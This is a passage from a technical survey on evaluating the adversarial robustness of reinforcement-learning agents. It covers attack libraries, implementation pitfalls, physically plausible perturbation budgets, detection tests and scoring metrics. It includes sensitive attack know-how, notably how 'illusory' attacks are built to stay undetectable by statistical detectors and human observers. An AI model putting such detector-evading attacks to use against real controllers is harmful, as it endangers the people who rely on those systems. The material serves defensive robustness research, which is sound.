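ART determined much of the experiment. Broda-Milian considered its ACG attack the strongest open-source attack with a fixed budget, but ACG worked only on classifiers, so the first victim had to choose from a list of charging rates. The attack also assumed one correct label per input. An agent that controls two batteries has two groups of logits, with one correct choice in each, and neither cross-entropy nor the difference-of-logits ratio in ART handles this. The agent therefore controlled one battery in one building, although CityLearn's challenge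 environment has up to five buildings and one SB3 agent could have controlled them all.

Software versions were another limit. The chosen environment came with CityLearn 2.0.0, which needed SB3 1.8.0, which was stable with PyTorch 1.12.1. ART was at version 1.16.0. With dependencies like these, an old simulator can rule out a new attack, because the attack may need a newer PyTorch than the agent can run on. Recording all four version numbers with the results lets someone else rebuild the test.

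ART has classes for regression models. A changelog reproduced by Safety CLI lists `PyTorchRegressor` and `KerasRegressor`, which would suit a network that outputs torques. But not every attack in the library accepts them. In the current documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, ACG and the related Auto-PGD still take a classifier and class labels. Their loss can be cross-entropy, the difference-of-logits ratio or whatever the model object defines. The last option lets the tester supply a custom loss, but the labels remain class labels. Presenting the action as two classes, as the bifurcation layer does, is therefore still a practical way to run these attacks on an agent with continuous actions.

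If the tester gives ART no labels, these attacks use the model's own predictions as labels. This is sensible for a classifier, but with a regression model and squared error, it compares the output with itself and produces the zero gradient described earlier, so the attack needs a random start. ACG and Auto-PGD make five random starts by default, but they start at the clean input if that number is set to zero.

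Some default settings also suit images better than robots. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the budget of both attacks to 0.3 and the step size to 0.1. If a tester lowers the budget to 0.075 for the Hopper but leaves the step size unchanged, the first step is larger than the whole budget. A wrong input range can cause a bigger error. Pixels often run from 0 to 1, but if the tester enters that range for the Hopper, an attack that clips its result turns a joint angle of −0.3 into 0. That change is four times the budget, and the damage it causes is wrongly attributed to the attack instead of the clipping.

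Foolbox and CleverHans are two other general libraries. RBC Borealis, a Canadian research lab, recalls that they were the only two tools it had when it began working on robustness in 2017. CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow, so the lab built its own library, AdverTorch, for PyTorch. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) lists Foolbox's support for reinforcement learning as limited and CleverHans's as absent. With either library, the tester still has to supply the episode loop and a loss function that suits real-valued actions.

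### RoAd-RL

Dedicated libraries provide the loop as well. The idea is not new: *The Faults in Our π*s* (2018) already reviewed simulation benchmarks alongside attacks and defences, and an older framework, RLAttack, predates most of the attacks on continuous agents. RoAd-RL, the library that Mohan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, runs agents from SB3 in Gymnasium environments and splits a test into parts that the tester can exchange separately:

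| Part | Method | Role |
|---|---|---|
| `Policy` | `act(obs) -> action` | Chooses the action |
| `DifferentiablePolicy` | `forward(obs)` and `loss(obs)` | Gives attacks a gradient |
| `Attack` | `apply(obs, policy, ctx) -> obs` | Perturbs the observation |
| `Defense` | `apply(obs, ctx) -> obs` | Filters the perturbed observation |
| `Metric` | `compute(episodes) -> MetricResult` | Computes a score from finished episodes |

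The argument `ctx` contains the perturbation budget, the step number and the random seed. At each step, the observation passes through the attack, then the defence, then the policy. The library's three attacks are FGSM, PGD and a saliency attack (JSMA) that changes only the most influential features, two per iteration by default. Its defences include averaging the last three observations, adding noise and rounding each feature to 4 bits.

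For continuous agents, the important method is `loss`. Mohan and colleagues state that every attack maximises the policy's loss at the current observation, but they give no formula for continuous actions. The *RoAd-RL* package page describes the method only as a differentiable loss, and its example uses an integer action. The obvious choice is the distance between the actions for the clean and disturbed observations, but `loss(obs)` receives only one observation, so the policy object would have to store the clean action first.

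A tester should check which loss the installed version uses, because FGSM can't work with some losses. If the loss measures distance from the clean action, FGSM returns the observation unchanged, while PGD works if the tester turns on its optional random start. In the library's benchmark, FGSM hardly affected the SAC agent on Lunar Lander and PGD harmed it considerably, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

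According to Mohan and colleagues, the norm also differs between agents, with an ℓ∞ budget for discrete policies and an ℓ2 budget for continuous ones. The same $\epsilon$ therefore allows only smaller perturbations against a continuous agent. Lunar Lander has 8 observation components, so changing each by $\epsilon$ gives an ℓ2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt8\approx2.8\epsilon$, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. In the highway driving task, which has 25 components, the length is $5\epsilon$. A continuous agent that seems more robust than a discrete one at the same $\epsilon$ may only have faced a smaller attack.

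The documentation is not consistent about this either. The paper gives FGSM with a sign step of size $\epsilon$, which would exceed the ℓ2 budget by those same factors. The *RoAd-RL* page lists both norms for FGSM and PGD but only ℓ∞ for the saliency attack. It is safest to set the norm explicitly and measure the resulting perturbation.

PGD's default step size can also be too small. The attack takes $K=10$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$, so it can move a feature by at most $\epsilon$ in total. If a random start places a feature at $-0.8\epsilon$ and the most harmful value is $+\epsilon$, ten steps under an ℓ∞ budget move it only to $+0.2\epsilon$. A step size of $2\epsilon/K$ is enough to cross the whole range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$.

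Separating the attack from the defence is convenient but favours the defence. The attack's `apply` receives the policy but not the defence, so the attack computes its gradient as if the defence weren't there. A real attacker who knew about the defence would include it in that calculation. Testers can cover this case by writing a policy class that contains the defence and attacking the combination.

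### advrl

RoAd-RL's attacks are based only on the current step, while advrl, a library that Andam and colleagues released in 2026, also includes attacks that account for future reward. It offers random perturbations, MAD, the critic attack, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, along with PPO and six robust training methods. The two libraries overlap little, and the choice between them depends largely on the agent. RoAd-RL has ready-made adapters for SB3's DQN, PPO and SAC agents, while advrl focuses on PPO agents trained within the library on MuJoCo robots.

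Each algorithm in advrl has its own program file and configuration file. The configuration for a training run names the environment and sets the network sizes, learning rates, observation normalisation and the schedule for increasing the perturbation budget. The tester can override any setting on the command line. An attack's configuration works the same way, with extra settings if the attack requires a trained attacker. For example, the file for MAD sets $\epsilon$, whether to use SGLD or power iteration, the number of episodes and seeds, and whether the agent uses its mean action.

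The attack command takes the folder of a trained agent, which holds more than the network's weights:

- the running mean, variance and count that normalise the observations
- the list of wrappers around the environment
- the full configuration and the exact command that started the training.

After an attack, the library saves the attack's configuration, the random seeds, the reward of every episode and summary statistics. Another researcher can use these files to recompute a result with a different metric, which would not be possible from a published average alone.

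### Software for forces and changed physics

An attack on actions is as easy to add to the loop as one on observations, because the tester alters `action` just before calling `env.step`. To change a robot's mass or push its body, the tester has to make the change inside the simulator, since neither `reset` nor `step` has an argument for it.

Two suites provide such disturbances ready-made. *Robust Gymnasium* covers several kinds of uncertainty, including noise, malicious attacks and the gap between simulation and reality. The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS), from 2024, has six MuJoCo tasks with set ranges for physical parameters, so a tester can search for the combination on which an agent performs worst. Both suites are better suited to the disturbances described in the previous section than to gradient attacks on observations.

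MuJoCo stores a robot's mass in the model and its position in separate data, and `reset` restores only the data. If a tester's disturbance code multiplies the mass by 1.1 at the start of each episode, the robot will have about 117 times its original mass after 50 episodes. An external force keeps acting on every later step of an episode until the code sets it to zero, so a push meant to be brief can last until the episode ends.

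### Perturbing before or after normalisation

Most continuous agents receive normalised observations: the software subtracts each feature's running mean and divides by its standard deviation. The attack can come before or after this. The same $\epsilon=0.075$ then means very different things:

| Standard deviation of the raw feature | Attack after normalisation: change in raw units | Attack before normalisation: change in normalised units |
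|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |

An attack on raw observations can shift a feature with a small spread by most of a standard deviation while barely changing one with a large spread. The published budgets for MuJoCo robots, such as 0.075 for the Hopper, refer to normalised observations. A tester who applies them to raw observations gets a return that isn't comparable with the published ones.

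The order of the wrappers determines which values the attack perturbs. An attack wrapper placed around the normalising wrapper perturbs normalised values, while one placed inside it perturbs raw values, and its gradient has to pass through the normalisation too. Order also matters when a wrapper stacks the last few images. An attack placed before the stacking changes each image once, while an attack placed after it can change the older images again at every step, which gives the attacker more power.

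Losing the normalisation statistics is worse than misplacing the attack. Without them, even the clean agent receives numbers on the wrong scale and may fall immediately, so a tester should reproduce the known clean return before attacking. The statistics must also stay fixed during the test, but SB3's normalising wrapper keeps updating them unless the tester switches this off. If the attack adds a constant offset to raw observations, the running mean then shifts towards the offset values, and normalisation gradually removes part of the offset. This effect is small after 2 million training steps, because a test of 50,000 steps would supply only about 2.4% of the data behind the mean, but it would be large if the statistics had started afresh.

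### Sampled or mean actions

SB3's `predict` samples from a stochastic policy unless the tester sets `deterministic=True`, while SB3's evaluation function uses the mean action by default. A tester can therefore easily measure the clean return with mean actions and the attacked return with sampled ones. The difference then includes the harm from the agent's own exploration noise, which is not adversarial regret. Both *attacks-on-drl* and advrl's sample configuration for MAD use the deterministic action.

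RoAd-RL gives episode $\ell$ of experiment $s$ the seed $(10007\,s+\ell)\bmod 2^{31}$, so that clean and attacked episodes can start from the same state and different experiments don't share episodes. But if the attack uses the same random number generator as a policy that samples its actions, the attack's random starts also change which actions the agent samples, so the attack should have its own generator.

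A run with $\epsilon=0$ catches many of these mistakes. The attack code runs in full but can't change anything, so in a deterministic simulation with fixed seeds, each episode's return should match the clean return exactly.

### Gradients that disappear

Calling `predict` inside a gradient attack usually stops the program because PyTorch finds no gradient to compute. This is inconvenient but harmless. A gradient that exists but equals zero is dangerous because it doesn't stop the program.

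Rounding is one such case. RoAd-RL's 4-bit defence rounds each feature to one of 16 values, and the rounded value stays constant until the input crosses into the next level, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the tester includes the rounding in the attacked model, PGD stays at its starting point and the defence seems perfect, even though a perturbation that crosses a level would change the action. To avoid this, testers usually leave the rounding out when computing the gradient but keep it when the victim acts.

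The tester can check the computed gradient with finite differences, by changing one feature slightly in each direction, recording the loss and comparing its slope with the gradient. The change has to be larger than any rounding increment, or the finite difference will be zero as well. The check should also start from a randomly disturbed observation, where a loss based on distance from the clean action has a usable slope.

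### Agents with memory

The loop at the start of this section discards the second value that `predict` returns. That value is empty for most SB3 agents, but for a recurrent agent it holds the memory of earlier observations, and the loop has to pass it back at the next step. Otherwise, the agent starts every step as if the episode had just begun, and testers may mistake its poor performance for an effect of the attack.

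The opposite mistake is to update the memory too often. PGD with ten iterations runs the network at least ten times per time step. If every run updates the memory, the agent will have processed ten or more observations before it acts. The attack should start each iteration from a copy of the memory left by the previous time step, and only the victim's final action choice should update it. A wrapper doesn't have access to the agent's memory, which makes it difficult to attack a recurrent agent from one.

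Attacks and defences can also keep state between steps. A moving average stores earlier observations, and an attack with a limited total budget must track how much it has used. This state must be reset for each episode. SB3's parallel environments reset automatically, so the observation returned with the last reward of one episode is the first observation of the next.

### Old simulators

Andam and colleagues found that the existing code for robust agents depended on version 2 of the MuJoCo environments, which nobody maintains any longer. The saved agents worked only with that code and those versions. The researchers used version 5 in their own experiments.

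Loading an old agent into a new environment sometimes fails visibly. The older Humanoid observation, for example, is longer than the current one, so an old agent's network can't process the current input. The Walker2d observation is still the same size, so an old agent loads without an error, but it controls a slightly different robot because version 5 raised the friction of the right foot from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left. A lower return in version 5 may therefore be unrelated to an attack. Clean and attacked returns should come from the same version, so a return from version 2 is not a suitable baseline for a test on version 5.

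### A coding error that spread

Testers can also inherit errors from the code they build on. Zhang and colleagues penalised changes in the action distribution during training and searched for the worst perturbation with SGLD, which needs its noise to move away from the clean observation. Andam and colleagues found an extra factor multiplying the noise in the original program.

The error matters most early in training. The perturbation budget starts near zero and grows slowly, and so does the step size $\eta$, which is the budget divided by the number of iterations. In the correct formula, the gradient term is proportional to $\eta$ and the noise term to $\sqrt{\eta}$. Making $\eta$ 100 times smaller shrinks the gradient term by a factor of 100 but the noise by only 10, so noise should dominate when steps are small. According to Andam and colleagues, the extra factor instead makes SGLD nearly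 the same as following the gradient alone, which doesn't move away from the clean observation.

An agent trained this way gets almost no penalty at first, so the published defence may be weaker than a correct version would be. MAD uses the same search at test time, but with the full budget from the start, so the error is probably less serious there.

The mistake spread because each group built on the previous group's code. The code for ATLA extended the original code, and the code for WocaR-RL, a later method that trains a network to estimate the worst-case return, extended ATLA's. One large file held several training methods and the tests, so errors were hard to spot.

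Andam and colleagues rewrote SGLD and added power iteration as an alternative. During one training run, they compared both with convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed limits on how far the network's output can move. One step of power iteration found larger changes in the output than ten steps of SGLD. SGLD's results were far below the guaranteed limits, but part of that gap may exist because the limits can be well above any change an attacker could achieve.

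They also found published code that differed from the accompanying papers. WocaR-RL's code left out the weights meant to emphasise critical states, and it computed the possible actions for a budget of 0.01 on every robot, although tests commonly use budgets from 0.05 to 0.15. For Radial, another defence that trains on worst-case limits, the loss in the code differed from the one in the paper. The version in advrl follows the paper, so its results may differ from those of the original group's published agents.

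## Choosing a perturbation that could really occur

Even a correctly coded attack can give the agent readings that no working sensor would produce. Most published attacks allow every feature to change by the same $\epsilon$. This makes sense for images, because all pixels measure brightness on one scale. But an observation vector may hold a temperature, a speed and a price, and a change of 0.05 means something different for each.

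Rescaling the features helps only if it is done correctly. The CityLearn simulator is meant to map each of the battery controller's readings to a range from 0 to 1, so $\epsilon=0.03$ should allow a change of up to 3% of each reading's range. Broda-Milian converted this budget into physical units, and the table compares the result with the average hourly change without an attack and with the limits of a more careful attack that Broda-Milian and colleagues used to study detection.

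| Reading | Uniform ε = 0.03 | Average hourly change | Restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 0.8 °C | 0.7 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Humidity | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Household load | 0.2 kWh | 0.4 kWh | 0.2 kWh |
| Electricity price | $0.01 per kWh | $0.02 per kWh | $0.01 per kWh |
| Net consumption | 26.9 kWh | 0.6 kWh | 0.4 kWh |
| Solar generation | 26.4 kWh | 0.2 kWh | 0 |

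CityLearn scales solar generation incorrectly, so the largest value in the data, about 3.5 kWh, becomes 0.004 instead of 1. At night, when the true reading is zero, a uniform budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change it to 26.4 or −26.4 kWh. Broda-Milian describes this shift as 75% of the feature's spread, but by the thesis's own figures, it is 7.5 times the largest real value.

### A budget for each feature

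The remedy is to give each feature $i$ its own budget $\epsilon_i$ and its own physical limits $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$|\delta_i|\le\epsilon_i,\qquad l_i\le s_i+\delta_i\le u_i$$

PGD needs only a small change for this. The attacker scales each feature's step to that feature's budget and clips the result to both limits after every iteration. A feature the attacker cannot reach, such as the controller's internal clock, gets a budget of zero.

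A tester can base $\epsilon_i$ on the sensor's accuracy, as with the 3° orientation error that made the ANYmal robot lose its balance. Normal variation in observations is a looser guide. Broda-Milian and colleagues used typical changes between observations to set their learned adversary's budgets, but these were roughly four to seven times the average hourly change and allowed temperature shifts of more than 4 °C. Budgets in physical units are also hard to compare across tasks. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* limits changes before normalisation, so its budgets are specific to each environment.

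Limiting each reading separately doesn't keep related readings consistent. Net consumption combines the household load, solar generation and the battery's charging, so changing the load alone leaves numbers that no longer add up. An attack can avoid this by changing only the independent readings and then recalculating the others. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that take tables of data, found that researchers enforced relations between features less often than limits on single features. It also warns that badly specified constraints can let invalid inputs through or exclude too many possible attacks.

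A tester who applies the constraints only after the attack can overstate a model's robustness. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults. When they ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained, compared with 2,832.3 when they enforced the constraints during the attack with the same perturbation budget. Filtering afterwards made the model look almost immune because the ordinary attack hardly ever searched among valid records.

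The same filtering problem affects tools that mark down implausible attacks in the final score. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, AURORA, for classifiers. It gives an attack full weight up to a threshold distance and a tenth of the weight at twice that distance. This keeps implausible attacks from dominating the score, but it can't reveal plausible attacks that the search missed.

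### Would anyone notice the attack?

Broda-Milian and colleagues reduced the budget of their CityLearn attack until the altered observations looked plausible. The attack used bifurcated PGD, which tries to reverse the agent's charging decisions. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.03 for most features, $4.8\times10^{-4}$ for net consumption, and zero for solar generation and the time and date, and kept every feature between 0 and 1. The attack still raised the SAC agent's electricity use by nearly 10%.

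They then compared the altered observations with the originals using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that is 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 as they move apart:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one sample, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. The first two terms measure how similar the observations are within each sample, and the last measures how similar they are across samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from chance differences. To estimate how large those differences can be, the test pools the samples, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD, here 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original.

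The researchers also needed to know what results the test gives on clean data. An episode covers a year, so winter and summer observations differ even without an attack. Splitting the clean data by month, week, day or alternate hours usually produced halves that differed according to the test. They eventually split the hours of each day at random, 12 to each half, and repeated this 100 times to get a baseline.

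| Attack on the SAC agent | MMD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 on every feature | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| ε = 0.05, time and date fixed | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 |
| ε = 0.03, time and date fixed | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 |
| Restricted attack | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.39 |
| Restricted attack, changes between successive observations | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 |

The restricted attack passed the MMD test, with a value below every baseline. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because the attack in the third row passed even more easily and could still report 26.4 kWh of solar generation. The kernel depends on the distance across all 31 features, so a shift of 0.03 in one of them barely changes the MMD, even if the resulting value is physically absurd. A simple upper limit on solar generation would have caught it.

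The baseline is also easy to meet, because every altered observation has a near-identical original in the other sample, whereas the two clean halves contain readings from different hours. A small perturbation can therefore easily produce a lower MMD than the two clean halves do.

The changes from one observation to the next revealed the attack. PGD starts afresh every hour, so it may raise the temperature reading by 0.03 in one hour and lower it by 0.03 in the next, which adds 0.06 to the apparent change. Under attack, the average hourly change in temperature was about 1.5 times its normal size. These changes had a p-value of 0% in the test.

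Forecast errors can also help reveal an attack. CityLearn gives the agent weather and price predictions for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead, and an attack can push a prediction and the later reading in opposite directions. The restricted attack increased the error of the temperature forecasts by 0.75 °C on average and by up to 1.6 °C. It also produced brief readings of sunlight at night, because the attacker could still alter the sunlight readings when they were zero. Broda-Milian suggests setting the perturbation budget for these readings to zero at those times.

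A real defender would find detection harder. Broda-Milian and colleagues compared the altered readings with the true ones, but a defender has only historical data, and normal readings drift as the local climate changes or households buy electric cars. Their test also used a whole year of data at once. Taken individually, 97.6% of the changes were within the range seen without an attack. An attacker might need only a few altered readings to cause a damaging peak in demand, but CityLearn can't show this because it doesn't model the wider grid. If a detector raises too many false alarms, operators may ignore it.

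### Attacks that stay consistent over time

An attacker who knows that the victim checks successive observations can make them consistent. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, turned this into a formal condition. Let $\rho_v(\cdot)$ be the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences without an attack, and $\rho_v(\cdot,\nu)$ the distribution under adversary $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack minimises the victim's return subject to

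$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_v(\cdot)\,\|\,\rho_v(\cdot,\nu)\big)\le\epsilon$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ limits how detectable the attack is, not how far it moves an observation. If the divergence is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no statistical test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

Their smallest example has one step and two starting states, A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Without an attack, the victim's average return is 1. An adversary that always shows the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim then sees A with probability 2/3, which reveals the attack. A perfect illusory adversary shows the wrong state every time in A and half the time in B. The victim still sees A with probability 1/3, and its average return falls to 1/6.

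For simulated robots, the perfect attack simulates a whole fake episode. It gives an imaginary robot the real robot's starting state, mirrored around the centre of the usual starting states. It then uses the simulator to calculate how the imaginary robot would respond to each of the victim's actions, and shows the victim the result. The victim therefore controls the imaginary robot well, while the real robot receives the same torques, chosen without any feedback on its position.

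The attacker can also train an $\epsilon$-illusory adversary by reinforcement learning. Calculating the divergence over whole episodes is too difficult for these tasks, so Franzmeyer and colleagues penalised a simpler quantity, the squared difference between the observation shown to the agent and the one that would physically follow from the previous observation shown. They increased the penalty whenever the average of this quantity over the last 50 steps exceeded the threshold.

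The victims were PPO agents with a detector trained on normal episodes and tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of them. The table gives the average return on the continuous-control tasks and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The SA-RL and $\epsilon$-illusory attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 per step, and the perfect attack had a looser limit of 1.

| Task | No attack | SA-RL | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
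|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 (3%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

Avoiding detection made the attacks weaker, but most still did severe damage. The exception was the perfect attack on the Hopper, perhaps because mirroring a starting state that is already close to the centre changes little. Even when SA-RL's budget was reduced to 0.05, the detector still flagged 76% to 100% of its episodes on these tasks.

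Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the $\epsilon$-illusory attack to this detector's sensitivity, so another detector might do better. On HalfCheetah, this detector flagged none of the attacked episodes but 3% of the normal ones, so unusually regular observations might themselves indicate an attack.

In one study, ten university students watched clips of Pendulum and of CartPole, which has discrete actions, and judged whether each clip showed the same system as an introductory video. They judged the system to be different in 34.2% of normal clips, 32.4% of $\epsilon$-illusory clips and 81.4% of SA-RL clips. On Pendulum alone, the figures were 31.5%, 37.0% and 96.3%. The difference between normal and illusory clips was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a modest one. An engineer with access to the numerical readings might also notice more than a student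 watching a short clip.

The experiments took place only in simulation, and the attacker knew exactly how each system responds to actions. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the method does not scale to camera images and that a consistent false history can still be far from the truth. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control could therefore expose the false history.

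*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that finds man-in-the-middle attackers with high probability over a long enough run, even if they attack only intermittently. This guarantee requires the agent to have an information advantage over the attacker, which it presumably lacks if the attacker knows the system perfectly.

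### Which budget to test

Researchers disagree about how much realism a robustness test needs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept that norm budgets don't match real threats, but they value a precise definition that anyone can test against. They also prefer worst-case attacks to random trials, which can easily miss a rare failure. They think a model that fails within a norm budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

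*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues, by contrast, that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real situation where those rules apply. A uniform budget that covers the controller's clock and allows 26.4 kWh of solar power at night would need such an example.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the set of realistic perturbations contains the set allowed by the norm budget, or the reverse. If the real attacker can do everything that the budget allows, failing the norm test implies a real weakness, as Carlini and colleagues expect. But if the real attacker can alter only some features within that budget, the agent may have failed because of a perturbation that the attacker could never produce. The norm test is then conservative, because an agent that withstands every perturbation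 within the budget also withstands the realistic ones. However, a failed attack alone doesn't prove that the agent withstands every perturbation within the budget.

With camera images, a norm budget can allow unnatural noise and still exclude the most dangerous changes. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driving agent approaching a crossing. Noise of up to 15/255 per pixel is visible but leaves the pedestrians in place, while the paper's attack generates a realistic image without them. The paper's attacks cut rewards by more than half in various environments and broke defences that had withstood attacks with large norm budgets.

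Physical limits constrain an attacker who warms a thermometer, but an intruder who rewrites network messages can send any number. With network access, a physically impossible reading is a realistic attack unless the controller rejects it or someone notices. The tester therefore has to know which checks the deployed system performs, as well as what its sensors can measure.

Testing with a realistic budget can show what a particular attacker could do to a particular installation, but it can't easily rank agents across tasks. The result also depends on the test's assumptions. For example, a test that assumes a fixed clock misses a possible attack if the controller sets its clock over the network. Norm-bounded attacks take less computation than realistic ones but can't always replace them in training. In experiments on text, botnet and malware classifiers, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic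 Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that training on unrealistic examples protected models against realistic attacks only under specific conditions.

Both tests can use the same attack code, so a tester can run them on the same agent, with the same $\epsilon$ for the features that the realistic attacker can reach. If the agent fails only under the uniform budget, its weakness depends on readings that the realistic test excludes, and a range check on the inputs may be an easier fix than retraining.

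## Scoring robustness and choosing the attackers

A robustness test produces a return for every episode, attacker, perturbation budget and random seed. The tester has to reduce these to a few numbers, and how they do it can determine which agent looks most robust. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) described the metrics of its time as ad hoc. Some papers reported the smallest $\epsilon$ at which an attack worked, others counted the steps an attacker needed, and mean return was the only measure they shared. Most later studies also report returns, but they don't all average over the same things.

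### The basic scores

Let $J(\epsilon)$ be the victim's average return under an attack with budget $\epsilon$, so that $J(0)$ is the clean return.

| Score | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Return under attack | $J(\epsilon)$ | How well the agent did without an attack |
| Adversarial regret | $J(0)-J(\epsilon)$ | Whether the agent was any good to begin with |
| Relative degradation | $\big(J(\epsilon)-J(0)\big)/J(0)$ | The same |
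| Action error | Average of $\lVert\pi(\tilde s_t)-\pi(s_t)\rVert$ over the episode | Whether the changed actions did harm |
| Normalised area | Area under the curve of $J$ against $\epsilon$, divided by $\epsilon_{\max}J(0)$ | The budget at which the agent failed |
| Worst case | Lowest $J(\epsilon)$ over all attackers | How many attackers came close to it |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Mean $J(\epsilon)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of attackers | Everything the other attackers did |

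Regret and relative degradation are misleading on their own because a weak agent has little return to lose. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two simulated Ant robots. One was trained purely for the worst case, and its return fell from 1,709 without an attack to 1,648 under the strongest attack, a loss of 4%. The other was trained with a penalty on changes in its action distribution, and its return fell from 5,367 to 2,355, a loss of 56%. The second robot had the higher return both with and without an attack, even though its relative degradation was much larger.

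Dividing by the clean return also fails when returns are negative. In the illusory-attack experiments described earlier, an attack lowered a Pendulum agent's return from −189 to −1,387. The ratio is 7.3, which looks like a sevenfold improvement. A tester can avoid this by measuring both returns from a fixed floor, such as the return of an agent that acts at random.

### When does an attack count as a success?

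On a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of inputs whose label changes. A continuous action has no label, so "success" can mean several things:

- The action changes at all. Nearly every perturbation achieves this.
- The action moves by more than some threshold.
- The action lands near a target. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which deals with attacks during training, accepts any action within a radius $r_a$ of the target, because an agent with infinitely many options will hardly ever match one exactly.
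- The action changes sign, as in the bifurcation attack on the battery controller.
- The victim fails at its task. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) uses a simple indicator of whether the robot ran far enough or reached its target.

An attack's success rate against a continuous agent can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as a success. Suppose an attack shifts a robot's torque by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30 over ten steps, and the robot keeps walking. The success rate is 100% if any shift counts, 50% if the shift must exceed 0.05, 30% if it must exceed 0.1, and 0% if the robot must fall.

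Broda-Milian and colleagues reported the success rate and the regret separately, which showed that attacks could change almost every action yet barely raise electricity use. Conversely, *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that defences based on training penalties can make successful attacks rarer without making the remaining ones less harmful.

### One score for several budgets

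Suppose an agent earns 300 without an attack, 270 at $\epsilon=0.01$, 180 at 0.025 and 60 at 0.05. Joining these points with straight lines gives three trapezoids:

$$\frac{300+270}{2}\times0.01+\frac{270+180}{2}\times0.015+\frac{180+60}{2}\times0.025=2.85+3.375+3=9.225$$

An agent that kept its clean return across the whole budget range would have an area of $300\times0.05=15$, so the normalised area is $9.225/15=0.615$. The plain average of the four returns, divided by 300, is higher, at 0.675, because three of the four tests used budgets in the lower half of the range.

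The score also depends on the range of $\epsilon$ tested. If the tester had stopped at $\epsilon=0.025$, the same agent would have scored 0.83. Agents that fail in very different ways can get the same score. An agent with returns of 300, 300, 240 and −66 also scores 0.615, but it is nearly unaffected up to $\epsilon=0.025$ and then collapses. A published area should therefore come with the curve, or at least the return at each budget.

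The choice of divisor changes what the score measures. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed divisor in ARB4WM, which gives weak agents low scores. Dividing by the agent's own clean return can make weak agents look robust, as the RoAd-RL results below show.

### One score for many attackers

Now suppose a tester fixes the budget and runs twenty attackers against one agent. Eighteen of them leave it with a return of 280, one leaves 150 and one leaves −50. The mean is

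$$\frac{18\times280+150-50}{20}=257$$

and the median is 280, so the agent looks robust. The 10% CVaR is the mean over the worst two attackers, $(150-50)/2=50$. A second agent that earns 240 against every attacker has a lower mean and a lower median, but its CVaR is 240. If a real attacker can try several attacks and keep the best, the second agent is much safer.

CVaR is less sensitive than the minimum to a single outlier, but it depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds twenty useless attackers that leave the first agent with 300, the worst 10% becomes four returns: −50, 150, 280 and 280. The CVaR rises from 50 to 165 although the agent hasn't changed, while the minimum stays at −50. CVaR is therefore useful for comparing agents that faced the same attackers, but not for comparing numbers from separate papers.

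The CVaR above averages over the worst attackers, but the CVaR in the RoAd-RL library presumably averages over the worst episodes under one attack, since the library's metrics take a list of episodes.

### What RoAd-RL found

Mohan and colleagues used normalised area to score six agents: DQN, PPO and SAC, each on Lunar Lander and a highway driving task. They ran each agent without an attack and under FGSM, PGD and a saliency attack, with and without defences that filter the observations. They tested each combination at five budgets from 0 to 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed and budget. The paper reports $6\times4\times8=192$ configurations and 115,200 episodes, but its text and results list only seven defence conditions, including no defence, which would make 168 configurations.

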